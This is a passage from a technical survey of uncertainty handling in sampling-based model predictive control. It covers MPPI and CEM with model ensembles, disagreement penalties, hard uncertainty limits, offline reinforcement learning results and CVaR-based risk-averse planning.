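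Suppose one plan costs 5 according to half the members and 17 according to the other half, while a second plan costs 10 according to all of them. The first plan has the higher average cost, 11. At λ = 1, its effective cost is

$$-\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-5} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-17}\right) \approx 5.7,$$

because the rollouts that cost 17 contribute almost nothing to the sum. If half the candidates are near each plan, the uncertain plan gets about 99 percent of the weight. (The variance formula would give −7, which is lower than either outcome, so the spread is too large for the approximation here.) The certain plan wins only if λ is above about 17.7.

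The exponential causes no such problem in the usual statement of MPPI, as in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), where the only random quantity is the noise that the planner adds to the controls. The method is meant to favour the noise that scores best, because the planner can send exactly those controls to the machine. But the planner can't choose which member of the ensemble is right. A single random rollout puts both kinds of randomness into the same exponential, so the planner treats a favourable model like a favourable action.

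### The same effect in CEM

CEM has no exponential, but keeping only the elites has a similar effect. If CEM samples 300 candidates, half of them near each of the two plans above, it might keep the best 30. About 75 of the 150 uncertain candidates draw a cost of 5, so all 30 elites come from that group. In the next iteration, CEM samples around the uncertain plan, which it scores at 5 even though the average cost is 11. If CEM had scored candidates by their exact average costs, all 30 elites would have come from the group near the certain plan.

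In *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) identified the general rule that, when scores are noisy, CEM optimises a quantile of a plan's score, such as the level that its best tenth of outcomes reach, rather than the expected score. They also proposed a variant, Proportional CE, that optimises the expected score, and found that it can improve solutions in noisy test problems. An earlier paper, *Cross-Entropy method* (2006), had suggested that quantile selection may fail on random problems unless the planner has a fairly good estimate of each option's expected score.

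The bonus from spread is more limited in CEM than in MPPI. A candidate becomes an elite if its score falls below a threshold, say 8. A plan with an average cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across its rollouts has about a 2 percent chance of scoring below 8. Raising the standard deviation to 5 raises the chance to about 34 percent, but it stays below 50 percent however large the spread. For a plan with an average cost of 6, the same increase lowers the chance from about 98 percent to 66 percent. Spread therefore helps only plans whose average cost is above the threshold, which is most candidates when one in ten becomes an elite.

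de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, draw the same distinction for the training of language models by reinforcement learning, where the scores are noisy returns. They compare selection rules by their certainty equivalent, the sure return that a rule treats as equal to a gamble. By this measure, exponential weighting seeks risk without limit, while a filter like CEM's seeks it only towards the selection threshold. They regard this bias as an unavoidable price of reducing noise by ranking samples.

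### Averaging before weighting

To avoid the trap, the planner can average the costs of a plan's particles first and only then compute weights or choose elites, which is what PETS does. With a limited number of particles, some of the bonus remains. If the P particles are independent, averaging them has the same effect on the plan's effective cost as raising the temperature in the formula above from λ to Pλ. For the plan that costs 5 or 17, with λ = 1, this gives:

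| Particles averaged | Effective cost of the uncertain plan | Plan preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | Uncertain |
| 5 | 8.0 | Uncertain |
| 10 | 9.3 | Uncertain |
| 20 | 10.1 | Certain (cost 10) |
| 100 | 10.8 | Certain (cost 10) |

Even with 20 particles, the planner only just makes the right choice. It can do better by giving every member the same number of particles instead of drawing members at random. The average then weights every member equally, and only the randomness within each member's predictions can distort it. This example has none, so the effective cost would be exactly 11. Some methods also replace the average with one that gives more weight to the worst particles, as *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) does for MPPI.

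### The cost in computing time

Scoring N plans with P particles each takes N × P rollouts. With the common CEM setting, 20 particles raise the number of rollouts per decision from 9,000 to 180,000. If each rollout has five model steps, that makes 900,000 predictions. A graphics processor can run many of these at once, but Chua and colleagues note that robots generally need at least 20 decisions a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each.

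With an ensemble of B networks, trajectory sampling evaluates only one network per particle at each step, while moment matching and distribution sampling evaluate all B. An ensemble of deterministic networks takes less computation because each member predicts only one outcome for a plan, so B particles are enough.

With a fixed number of rollouts, the planner can score fewer plans using more particles for each. For example, 9,000 rollouts can score 9,000 plans with one particle each, or 450 plans with 20. If true costs are standard normal, the best of 9,000 plans has a cost of about −3.8 and the best of 450 about −3.0. Using 20 particles therefore makes the best available plan about 0.8 standard deviations worse, but reduces the random error in each score by a factor of about 4.5. This is usually worthwhile if the plans differ much in uncertainty, but less so if their rollouts hardly vary.

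### An MPPI planner with sampled output weights

*Reservoir Predictive Path Integral Control for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Inoue, Matsumori and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for each extra sample by using a different kind of model, an echo state network. This is a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their random starting values, so only the output weights need training. After every measurement, a least-squares update adjusts those weights and gives a covariance matrix describing their uncertainty. The planner draws ten sets of output weights from the resulting distribution and scores each of 1,000 plans with all ten. It draws new weights at every step of the rollout, as TS1 does with ensemble members.

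The slowest part of a prediction is updating the network's 400 internal values, and all ten samples share that computation, so scoring ten times as many outcomes takes only about one and a half times as long. Inoue and colleagues tested the method on a simulated nonlinear spring, the Duffing oscillator, and on a set of four connected water tanks. The controller learned each system from scratch as it ran.

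| | Control cost, spring | Time per decision, spring | Control cost, tanks | Time per decision, tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI without weight samples | 1,247 | 0.030 s | 1,451 | 0.033 s |
| MPPI with ten weight samples | 1,155 | 0.044 s | 1,395 | 0.053 s |

The samples lowered the cost by about 7 percent on the spring and 4 percent on the tanks. Inoue and colleagues attribute this to minimising the expected cost over possible models, but their algorithm doesn't quite do that. It computes exp(−S/λ) for every combination of plan and weight sample and adds up the results for each plan. This is the exponential average again, so the weight samples that give a plan the lowest cost count most towards its total. They also state in a proposition that the corresponding quantity, the free energy, can't exceed the expected cost.

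The method still beat plain MPPI, so the bonus didn't outweigh the benefit of trying several models. This may be because drawing new weights at every step lets much of the variation cancel before the planner computes the exponential. Averaging the ten costs first would take almost no extra time and remove most of the bonus. Inoue and colleagues don't report a comparison with that approach, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain their version achieves.

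### A planner for mobile networks

*Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni et al., 2026) applies the PETS design to saving energy in mobile phone networks. An operator can switch off some radio cells in an area when traffic is low, but the remaining cells may then become too slow. Once an hour, the planner decides which cells to switch off. It uses five transformer networks, TS∞ with 40 particles, and four CEM iterations of 100 candidates, or 16,000 rollouts per decision. This takes several seconds on a graphics processor, which would be too slow for a robot but is fine for an hourly decision.

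Averaging the cost over particles can make a planner cautious even without a penalty on disagreement. Each hour that a cell stays awake adds 1 to the cost, and each hour in which sleep pushes the speed below a limit adds 10. Ignoring later hours, sleep therefore has the lower average cost only if fewer than four of the 40 particles predict a speed below the limit. If the planner instead used only the average predicted speed, it could put the cell to sleep even when a quarter of the particles fell below the limit, because the average could still be above it.

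In simulation, the probabilistic ensembles made the planner more cautious than the deterministic models did. In one example, a deterministic model failed to predict a drop in speed and the planner broke the limit twice, while a probabilistic ensemble predicted the drop early enough for the planner to wake the cell.

The results on real data were less clear. Bouton and colleagues replayed a week of recordings from a live network and estimated how often a neighbouring frequency band would have been at least 60 percent full if it had taken all the traffic of a sleeping cell.

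| Controller | Speed limit | Sleep per day | Time at least 60% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | none | 4.5 hours | 0.4% |
| Deterministic ensemble | 50 Mbit/s | 18.4 hours | 1.9% |
| Probabilistic ensemble | 50 Mbit/s | 16.0 hours | 2.2% |
| Deterministic ensemble | 60 Mbit/s | 13.4 hours | 1.1% |
| Probabilistic ensemble | 60 Mbit/s | 11.0 hours | 1.5% |

At both limits, the probabilistic ensemble let cells sleep less and still produced slightly more congestion, though the differences in congestion are small next to their standard deviations of four to five percentage points. Bouton and colleagues suggest that the cost function should have included congestion, or that the probabilistic models may have been less accurate. A cautious planner with an inaccurate model can keep the wrong cells awake. Model design also confounds the comparison, because the deterministic models in this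 test were of a type that tended to ignore whether a cell was switched off.

How to interpret these results also depends on how the planner carried uncertainty forward, which the paper describes in two ways. The main text and pseudocode describe TS∞, with one member per particle, but the appendix describes drawing each step from a single Gaussian fitted to all five members. In the second version, a member's consistent errors would partly cancel over the rollout, as they do under TS1. For the deterministic ensembles, the appendix says that the planner carries only the average prediction forward, so disagreement between members doesn't affect the score. In simulation, these ensembles still broke the speed limit less often than a single deterministic network, which suggests that averaging the predictions alone gave some benefit.

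## Penalising plans on which the models disagree

A planner that only averages over an ensemble gives two plans with the same average cost the same score, even if the members' predictions are close together for one plan and far apart for the other. The pessimistic score $\tilde{C}_i = \hat{C}_i + \kappa u_i$ distinguishes them, where $\hat{C}_i$ is now the average predicted cost over the B members and $u_i$ measures how far their predictions differ.

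### What the penalty guarantees

Suppose that $u_i$ bounds the model's error on every candidate, so that $|\hat{C}_i - C_i| \le u_i$. Let i* be the plan with the lowest value of $\hat{C} + u$, and let j be any candidate. Then

$$C_{i^*} \;\le\; \hat{C}_{i^*} + u_{i^*} \;\le\; \hat{C}_j + u_j \;\le\; C_j + 2u_j.$$

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because no plan scores lower than i*. Since j can be any candidate, the true cost of the chosen plan is at most the minimum of $C_j + 2u_j$ over all candidates.

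Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives only $C_{i^*} \le C_j + u_j + u_{i^*}$, and $u_{i^*}$ might be the largest uncertainty in the batch. Suppose a slow line through a bend has a true cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while some fast lines have an uncertainty of 50. The selected plan then costs at most 12 with the penalty, but the bound rises to 61 without it. With the penalty, the planner therefore needs a reliable prediction for just one good plan, provided the uncertainty estimates show which predictions are unreliable.

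That proviso is hard to meet because the planner might choose any candidate, so none may have a true cost above $\hat{C}_i + u_i$. The more candidates the search considers, the more likely an exception becomes. If the errors are normal and independent with a known standard deviation σ, then u = 1.6σ is enough for a single plan with 95 percent confidence. Covering 100 plans at once requires 3.3σ, and covering 9,000 requires 4.4σ. In practice σ is unknown, and ensemble disagreement is only an estimate of it. That estimate can be close to zero when all the members make the same mistake.

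In the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, using σ as the uncertainty estimate with κ = 1 gives the best familiar plan a score of about −2.5 + 0.2 = −2.3 and the best unfamiliar plan about −4.9 + 3 = −1.9. The best familiar plan now scores lower on average, but batches vary, and an unfamiliar plan still has the lowest score in roughly four batches out of ten. The selected plan's true cost averages about −1.8, compared with −0.7 without a penalty and −2.4 if the planner ignored the unfamiliar group. With κ = 2, the planner selects an unfamiliar plan in only about one batch in twenty, and the average true cost falls to −2.3.

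These values of κ suit a batch of 100 candidates. With 9,000 candidates and κ = 1, the best unfamiliar plan scores about −7.2 and the best familiar one −3.7, so the planner again chooses unfamiliar plans. Raising κ to about 2.2 only makes the two scores equal. Enlarging the search without raising κ therefore makes the planner less cautious.

### What the penalty changes in MPPI and CEM

In MPPI, the penalty multiplies a plan's unnormalised weight by a factor between 0 and 1:

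$$e^{-(\hat{C}_i + \kappa u_i)/\lambda} = e^{-\hat{C}_i/\lambda}\cdot e^{-\kappa u_i/\lambda}.$$

With κu = 2 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.14, so the plan keeps a little weight, and many such plans together can have a lot. If 90 of 100 candidates carry this penalty and all 100 would otherwise have equal weight, the 90 keep 55 percent of the total. Reducing their share to 10 percent would require κu = 4.4.

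In CEM, the penalty changes which plans become elites, and the effect builds up over the iterations. In the two-group example, about three of the ten elites are unfamiliar without a penalty. With κ = 1, about one in ten is unfamiliar, the same share as among the candidates, so refitting no longer moves the search away from the data. With κ = 2, fewer than one in fifty are, so each iteration moves the search back towards familiar plans.

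A penalty has no effect if every candidate receives the same one. *K-PWM* (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an uncertainty-aware MPPI planner for simulated robots. Its cost function penalises the trace of the predicted covariance matrix, which is the sum of the predicted variances. But the planner computes that matrix only once, along the plan it starts from, and adds the same penalty to the cost of all 2,000 candidates. The penalty therefore cancels and doesn't affect the weights, as stated in the paper's appendix. The planner tracked circles with errors of 0.8 to 6.1 millimetres on four robots, but these results don't measure the effect of penalising uncertainty.

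Computing the covariance separately for each candidate would let the penalty affect their ranking, but it might still not identify unfamiliar plans. The model adds the same noise covariance at every step, whether or not the recordings contain anything similar. Differences between candidates would reflect how strongly each plan's dynamics amplify the existing uncertainty, not where data is missing.

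### From simulated pushing to real robots

*Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Arruda, Mathew and colleagues, 2017) describes an early MPPI planner whose penalty differs between candidates. The planner pushes a box across a table to a goal. An ensemble of ten networks predicts the box's next position and orientation. The cost of each step is $115\,\hat{\sigma}$ plus half the squared distance to the goal, where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the ensemble's predicted standard deviation. This standard deviation includes both the randomness the networks predict and the disagreement between them.

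In simulation, after training on 261 pushes, the planner pushed the box straight through a region of high uncertainty with the penalty off and around it with the penalty on. The planner looked only two pushes ahead, and Arruda and colleagues switched the penalty off after 150 pushes. They show one path of each kind and no success rates, so the comparison shows that the penalty can redirect a plan but doesn't test whether it improves results. They also ran the planner on a real robot, but with the penalty set to zero, because the robot's arm couldn't always carry out the wider detours.

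Balancing the penalty against the distance to the goal was difficult. Arruda and colleagues report better performance from a two-stage version that first searches for a path with low uncertainty and then uses MPPI to follow it without a penalty.

The idea spread through offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a network that maps each state to an action) on a fixed set of recordings. MOPO (2020) trains the policy inside a learned model and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at every simulated step. Its experiments compared penalties based on the networks' learned variances with penalties based on the largest deviation of any member from the ensemble's mean. The two did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the variance penalties did better on tasks outside the recorded distribution. Both did much better than no penalty. MOReL, published in the same year,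 also penalises disagreement, although its theory describes a hard limit on model error, beyond which the simulated episode ends in a state with a very low reward.

Training fixes how cautious such a policy is, whereas a planner can apply a new κ at the next decision. Two offline methods use a planner at run time. MBOP, by Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, samples its candidates around a policy that imitates the recorded actions, and MOPP, by Zhan and colleagues, also discards rollouts whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

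*Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) applied penalised planning to a real robot that works from camera images. The planner penalises disagreement among an ensemble of value networks, which estimate the return that follows a state and action. This needs little enough computation to run on the robot, though an ensemble of the whole world model might estimate uncertainty better. The robot reached high success rates on familiar and new tasks after only 20 real trials. As the robot collects data and retrains the networks, their disagreement falls and the penalty shrinks without a change to κ. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used an uncertainty-aware model to train robots from recordings.

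### How to measure disagreement

These methods measure uncertainty in different ways, and few people had compared them before *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021). Lu and colleagues tested six measures against the true prediction error on two simulated robots, a runner (the half-cheetah) and a one-legged hopper.

In the transfer test, they trained each ensemble on one set of recordings and evaluated it on recordings of other policies. In the exploitation test, which is closer to what a planner does, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' simulated steps in the true simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

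| Measure | Runner, transfer | Hopper, transfer | Runner, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance that any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
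| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble's standard deviation and variance perform slightly better than the other measures, but the top four are close. On the runner, all four get noticeably worse in the exploitation test, so they are least reliable on the plans that make a penalty necessary.

The largest predicted variance does well even though it doesn't measure disagreement. One likely reason is that the simulated robots have no randomness, so a network can predict a large variance only because it fits the data badly. On a noisy robot, the same measure would also penalise the noise. The ensemble's standard deviation in the table has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it combines the members' average variance with the spread of their means. To penalise only missing knowledge, a planner should use the spread of the means.

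Measures that take a maximum also depend on the number of ensemble members. If the members' predictions are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the largest distance between any two of them averages 2.3s for five members, 3.1s for ten and 5.0s for a hundred, while the standard deviation of the predictions stays near s. Adding members therefore strengthens a penalty based on a maximum, and the engineer has to retune κ.

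Lu and colleagues also checked whether the measures detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. The ensemble's standard deviation identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of 0.90, but the tenth of inputs furthest from the recordings with an AUROC of only 0.79. This is useful for a planner because a plan can be unlike anything in the recordings and still be predicted accurately. Limiting the sampled actions to the recorded range would rule out such a plan.

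### States or costs, single steps or whole plans

Disagreement about states and disagreement about cost can differ a lot. If a robot arm drops a bolt that doesn't affect its task, the ensemble members may disagree about where the bolt rolls. A penalty on state disagreement would count this against the plan, but a penalty on cost disagreement would not. State penalties also have to combine quantities in different units, such as metres and radians, so the result depends on how the engineer scales them.

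Comparing predicted costs avoids the problem of units but can miss a disagreement. Suppose half the members predict that a push will leave a block 10 centimetres to the left of the target, and the other half predict 10 centimetres to the right. If the cost is the distance to the target, all members predict the same cost and the penalty is zero, even though their disagreement about the push is a reason to distrust both predictions.

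The planner can add up the disagreement at every step or measure the spread of the total cost at the end. To compute the disagreement at each step, every member predicts the next state from the same current state, so the sum ignores how the differences later grow or shrink. In the earlier calculation of compounding errors, an error of δ at each of 25 steps could grow to 470δ when the system stretched gaps by a factor of 1.2 per step, but the single-step disagreements would add up to only 25δ. In a system that pulls different states together, such as a ball rolling into a groove, the sum would instead exaggerate the uncertainty. The spread over whole rollouts with one member per particle (TS∞) captures both effects if the members are stable enough for long rollouts.

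Summing the penalty over steps also makes the choice between variance and standard deviation important, although both rank single steps in the same order. If one plan has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of ten steps and another has 1 at a single step and 0 at the rest, the standard deviations sum to 1 for both plans. The variances sum to 0.1 for the first plan and 1 for the second, so a variance penalty penalises isolated spikes much more heavily. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the variance never did well on the hopper but worked better than the standard deviation on the runner.

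### Soft penalties and hard limits

A hard limit bans any plan whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and leaves the scores of all other plans unchanged. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, argue for limits of this kind. They give an upper bound on how much a model can overestimate a return. The bound is a sum over the steps of the rollout, and every term depends on the worst model error in the region where the planner or policy uses the model. Shortening the horizon reduces the sum but makes decisions short-sighted. The alternative is to stay in a region where the worst error is small.

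Their method ends a simulated rollout when the epistemic uncertainty of a single step, or the total accumulated since the start, becomes too large. A small unicycle robot using this method learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional model predictive controller. This result is evidence about policy training, where ending a rollout early only reduces the amount of training data.

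Ending rollouts early can make a sampling-based planner favour the most uncertain plans. If each step costs 1, a plan that stops after 5 of 25 steps has a predicted cost of 5 instead of 25. The planner therefore has to discard such a plan or assign a high cost to the missing steps. A hard limit also does not help the planner choose when every candidate exceeds it, whereas a soft penalty still ranks the less uncertain plans first.

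A limit on disagreement can lower performance if it is too strict. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ended each simulated rollout once the disagreement passed a limit. The average score on 12 locomotion datasets, where 100 is roughly expert level, was 80.1 with the limit at the highest disagreement in the recorded data and 22.5 with the limit at the 90th percentile. The stricter limit shortened the rollouts, so more of each estimated return came from a learned value for what followed the rollout, and that value was far too optimistic. A planner that adds a learned value to the end of its plans could have the same problem.

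### Choosing the penalty weight

κ converts uncertainty into cost, so its size depends on the units of both. Arruda and colleagues' weight of 115 looks extreme next to the usual values of 1 or 5. But in their cost function, being one unit of distance from the goal costs only 0.5 per step, the same as a predicted standard deviation of about 0.004.

No single penalty weight works everywhere. MOPO's experiments used only 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues ran an automatic search over the weight, the uncertainty measure, the number of ensemble members and the rollout length, separately for 12 datasets. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, partly because the measures have different scales. The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2. The search often combined larger weights with rollouts of more than 40 steps, which the usual settings avoid. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that errors tend to come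 as sudden spikes from which a rollout can recover, so penalising the spikes makes long rollouts usable.

They also tried adjusting the weight during training until the penalty met a fixed target. With one target for all the datasets, the average score was 49.0, which is 43 percent higher than MOPO's with a weight tuned separately for each environment. Using a single target is closer to what an engineer could do in practice, because tuning the weight requires a way to tell which values work. Researchers using a benchmark can test each policy in the simulator, but someone with only recorded data can't. If trials on the real machine were easy to run, collecting new data would be a better remedy anyway.

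The engineer can calibrate κ from recordings alone, using data held out from training. The engineer computes $(C - \hat{C})/u$ for each held-out stretch of actions and sets κ to a high percentile of these values, say the 95th. This gives κ the right scale, but recorded stretches mostly resemble the training data and, unlike the planner's chosen plans, were not selected for low predicted cost. The costs of the chosen plans will therefore exceed the bound more than 5% of the time, so this value is better treated as a lower limit for κ.

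### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian could object that a planner with a correct average needs no penalty at all. Write D for the recordings, and suppose that the ensemble members are random draws from the correct posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible systems given D. Suppose also that there are enough members to make the average exact. Then $\hat{C}_i = E[C_i \mid D]$ for every plan. The planner's choice i* depends only on D and on its own random numbers, which carry no further information about the system, so

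$$E[C_{i^*} \mid D] = \hat{C}_{i^*}.$$

On average, the chosen plan's cost equals its predicted cost, however many candidates the planner has compared. No other way of choosing, including a pessimistic one, gives a lower expected cost.

This is compatible with the optimizer's curse, which assumes that errors average zero given the true costs, whereas here they average zero given the data. In the two-group example, ranking the plans by their posterior average, $\hat{C}/(1+\sigma^2)$, selects the familiar plan without any κ.

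The conclusion follows from the premises, so a case for pessimism has to reject one of them. The weakest is that the ensemble members are draws from a correct posterior. Where data is missing, a correct posterior pulls the estimate back towards a prior expectation, as dividing by 10 did for the unfamiliar plans. Five networks with different starting weights extrapolate instead, and averaging them does not reduce any error they all share. A penalty on disagreement can make up for this only if shared errors tend to be larger where the members disagree more. Lu and colleagues' correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 suggest this is often true, but far from always.

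Too few members also break the argument, even if each is a perfect draw. Let s be the posterior standard deviation of a plan's cost. An average over B members then has a random error of $s/\sqrt{B}$, and the planner selects for errors in the plan's favour. If all candidates have the same expected cost and their errors are independent, the winner's average is too low by the following amounts:

| Members | 100 candidates | 9,000 candidates |
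|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1s | 1.7s |
| 100 | 0.25s | 0.38s |

Real candidates share the same members, so their errors partly coincide and the bias is smaller. Still, a suitable penalty for this problem would shrink as the ensemble grows. Ni and colleagues, who train policies without a penalty, report results consistent with this. Their average locomotion score rose from 65.9 with 5 members to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100.

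The remaining premise is that only the expected cost matters. Ranking plans by their exact average cost favours a plan that costs 5 or 17 with equal probability, for an average of 11, over a plan that certainly costs 11.5. Someone who can't tolerate a cost of 17 may reasonably prefer the certain plan, but this risk preference would remain even with a perfect model. A score that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes expresses it more directly than a penalty on disagreement.

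### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues test the Bayesian position in practice with NEUBAY. They train a policy with memory on rollouts from 100 networks, one network per rollout, to maximise the average return. The policy can use its memory to infer during an episode which of the networks the real system resembles.

They illustrate the advantage with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the player always chooses A. The Bayesian player tries B briefly and then stays with the better machine. Trying B loses a little if B is worse and gains a lot if it is better. If every payout rate for B is equally likely, always playing A pays 0.5 per round on average, while a player who quickly learned B's rate could approach 0.625.

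Ni and colleagues added a penalty for model disagreement to their own method on realistic tasks and varied its weight. They divided the disagreement by its average over the recordings, so a weight of 1 subtracts one unit of reward at a typical recorded step.

| Average score | κ = 0 | κ = 0.04 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 1 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
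| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze navigation, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Using no penalty (κ = 0) was best or practically tied for best in every row. But the comparison favours κ = 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for each dataset without a penalty and kept them when they added one. The effect of a penalty also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on recordings of a moderately good hopper, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. These two datasets needed different penalty weights.

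NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor controllers and on 5 of 7 from moderately good controllers with varied actions. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets from moderately good controllers with a narrow range of actions. Ni and colleagues suspect that the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly when the data is narrow, and they suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Even without the penalty, NEUBAY is somewhat cautious, since it ends rollouts when the disagreement exceeds anything in the recordings.

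A planner with a frozen model has less to gain from dropping the penalty than NEUBAY, whose policy can try an uncertain action, observe the result and change its behaviour within the episode. An MPPI or CEM planner that replans with the same five networks doesn't learn from the results of its actions.

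## Risk-averse scoring with CVaR in MPPI and CEM

A risk-averse score is based on a plan's worst predicted outcomes rather than its average outcome. Suppose a planner rolls out two plans ten times each, with random disturbances. Plan A takes a fast line and has a cost of 10 in nine rollouts, but in the tenth the car hits a wall and the cost is 60. Plan B takes a slower line and has a cost of 18 in every rollout. A planner that minimizes average cost will choose plan A, whose average is 15, but someone who can't risk a crash would choose plan B.

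### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest cost that a plan stays at or below with probability α or more:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{t : P(C \le t) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \operatorname{VaR}_r(C)\,dr.$$

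At α = 0.9, plan A has a VaR of 10, because nine of its ten rollouts cost 10 or less. Its CVaR is 60, the cost of the one rollout that makes up the worst tenth. Both measures are 18 for plan B. A planner that minimizes CVaR therefore picks plan B, while one that minimizes VaR picks plan A, because VaR doesn't account for how bad the worst tenth is.

To estimate CVaR from P rollouts, the planner sorts their costs and averages the highest (1 − α)P of them, rounding up if that isn't a whole number. Some papers define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above the VaR. The two definitions agree when costs vary continuously. They differ for plan A, where every rollout costs at least the VaR of 10, so the second definition averages all the rollouts and gives 15. The meaning of α also varies between papers. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025),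 α is the size of the tail, so 0.1 there corresponds to 0.9 here.

CVaR at α = 0 is the plain average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. Plan B becomes the better choice once α exceeds 0.375. If costs are normally distributed, CVaR equals the average plus about 0.80 standard deviations at α = 0.5, 1.75 at 0.9 and 2.06 at 0.95. So at α = 0.9, it ranks plans the same way as a pessimistic score with κ = 1.75. The two scores differ when costs are skewed, such as when a plan usually goes well but occasionally ends in a crash.

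### How other measures of risk compare

Some common alternatives go wrong on a third plan. Plan C costs 18 in nine rollouts and 0 in the tenth, so it never costs more than plan B.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15 | 18 | 16.2 | A |
| Average plus standard deviation | 30 | 18 | 21.6 | B |
| Average plus variance | 240 | 18 | 45.4 | B |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | 37.6 | 18 | 17.1 | C |
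| VaR at 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 18 | A |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 60 | 18 | 18 | B or C |
| Worst case | 60 | 18 | 18 | B or C |

Variance penalizes outcomes that are better than expected as much as those that are worse. Wang, So and colleagues (2020) give this as their main reason for rejecting it in *Adaptive Risk Sensitive Model Predictive Control with Stochastic Search*. In the table, using either variance or standard deviation leads the planner to choose plan B over plan C, even though C is never worse than B.

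Exponential utility scores a plan by

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\left[e^{\theta C}\right],$$

with a positive θ, so high costs dominate the average. This is the formula behind the trap of a single random rollout, with the sign reversed, so it penalises spread instead of rewarding it. The difficulty with exponential utility is choosing θ. At θ = 0.01, plan A scores only 16.3 and beats plan B. Multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying θ by ten, so a change of units can reverse the decision. CVaR has no such problem, since α is a share of outcomes.

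VaR can also miss a risk that is spread over several parts of a plan. If each of two independent stretches of road carries an 8 percent chance of a cost of 50, the VaR at 0.9 is zero for each stretch. The chance of at least one such cost is about 15 percent, so the VaR for the whole drive is 50. The CVaR of a total cost never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. This property and three simpler ones make CVaR a coherent risk measure. The simpler ones are that a plan that never costs more than another can't score worse, that doubling all costs doubles the score, and that adding a fixed cost adds the same amount to the score.

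The worst-case cost is also a coherent risk measure, but it doesn't account for how likely that cost is. A plan with a cost of 60 in one of every hundred rollouts and 10 in the rest has the same worst case as plan A. Its CVaR at 0.9 is only 15, because the crash makes up a tenth of the worst 10% of rollouts.

### RA-MPPI step by step

*Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, by Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras, adds a CVaR limit to MPPI. Their planner, RA-MPPI, makes each decision as follows:

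1. Draw 1,024 candidate plans and roll each through the nominal model, which has no disturbances. This gives every plan its ordinary MPPI cost.
2. Roll each plan out another 300 times through a noisy version of the model, with a random disturbance at every step.
3. Add up the running costs of each noisy rollout and average the highest 1 − α share. This average is the plan's CVaR.
4. If the CVaR exceeds a threshold, add ten times the CVaR to the plan's ordinary cost. Otherwise leave the cost unchanged.
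5. Compute the MPPI weights from the adjusted costs and update the plan as usual.

Computing one CVaR per plan before the weighting also avoids giving extra weight to rollouts that did well by chance. An optional step spreads the noisy costs further from their average, which makes the planner more sensitive to risk.

With the settings Yin and colleagues used, the penalty they describe as a soft filter almost excludes plans that exceed the threshold. One of the thresholds they tested was 0.6, and the temperature λ was 0.35. A plan just above that threshold receives a penalty of 6, which multiplies its unnormalised weight by $e^{-6/0.35}$, less than one ten-millionth. Unlike outright exclusion, the penalty still ranks the candidates when all of them exceed the threshold.

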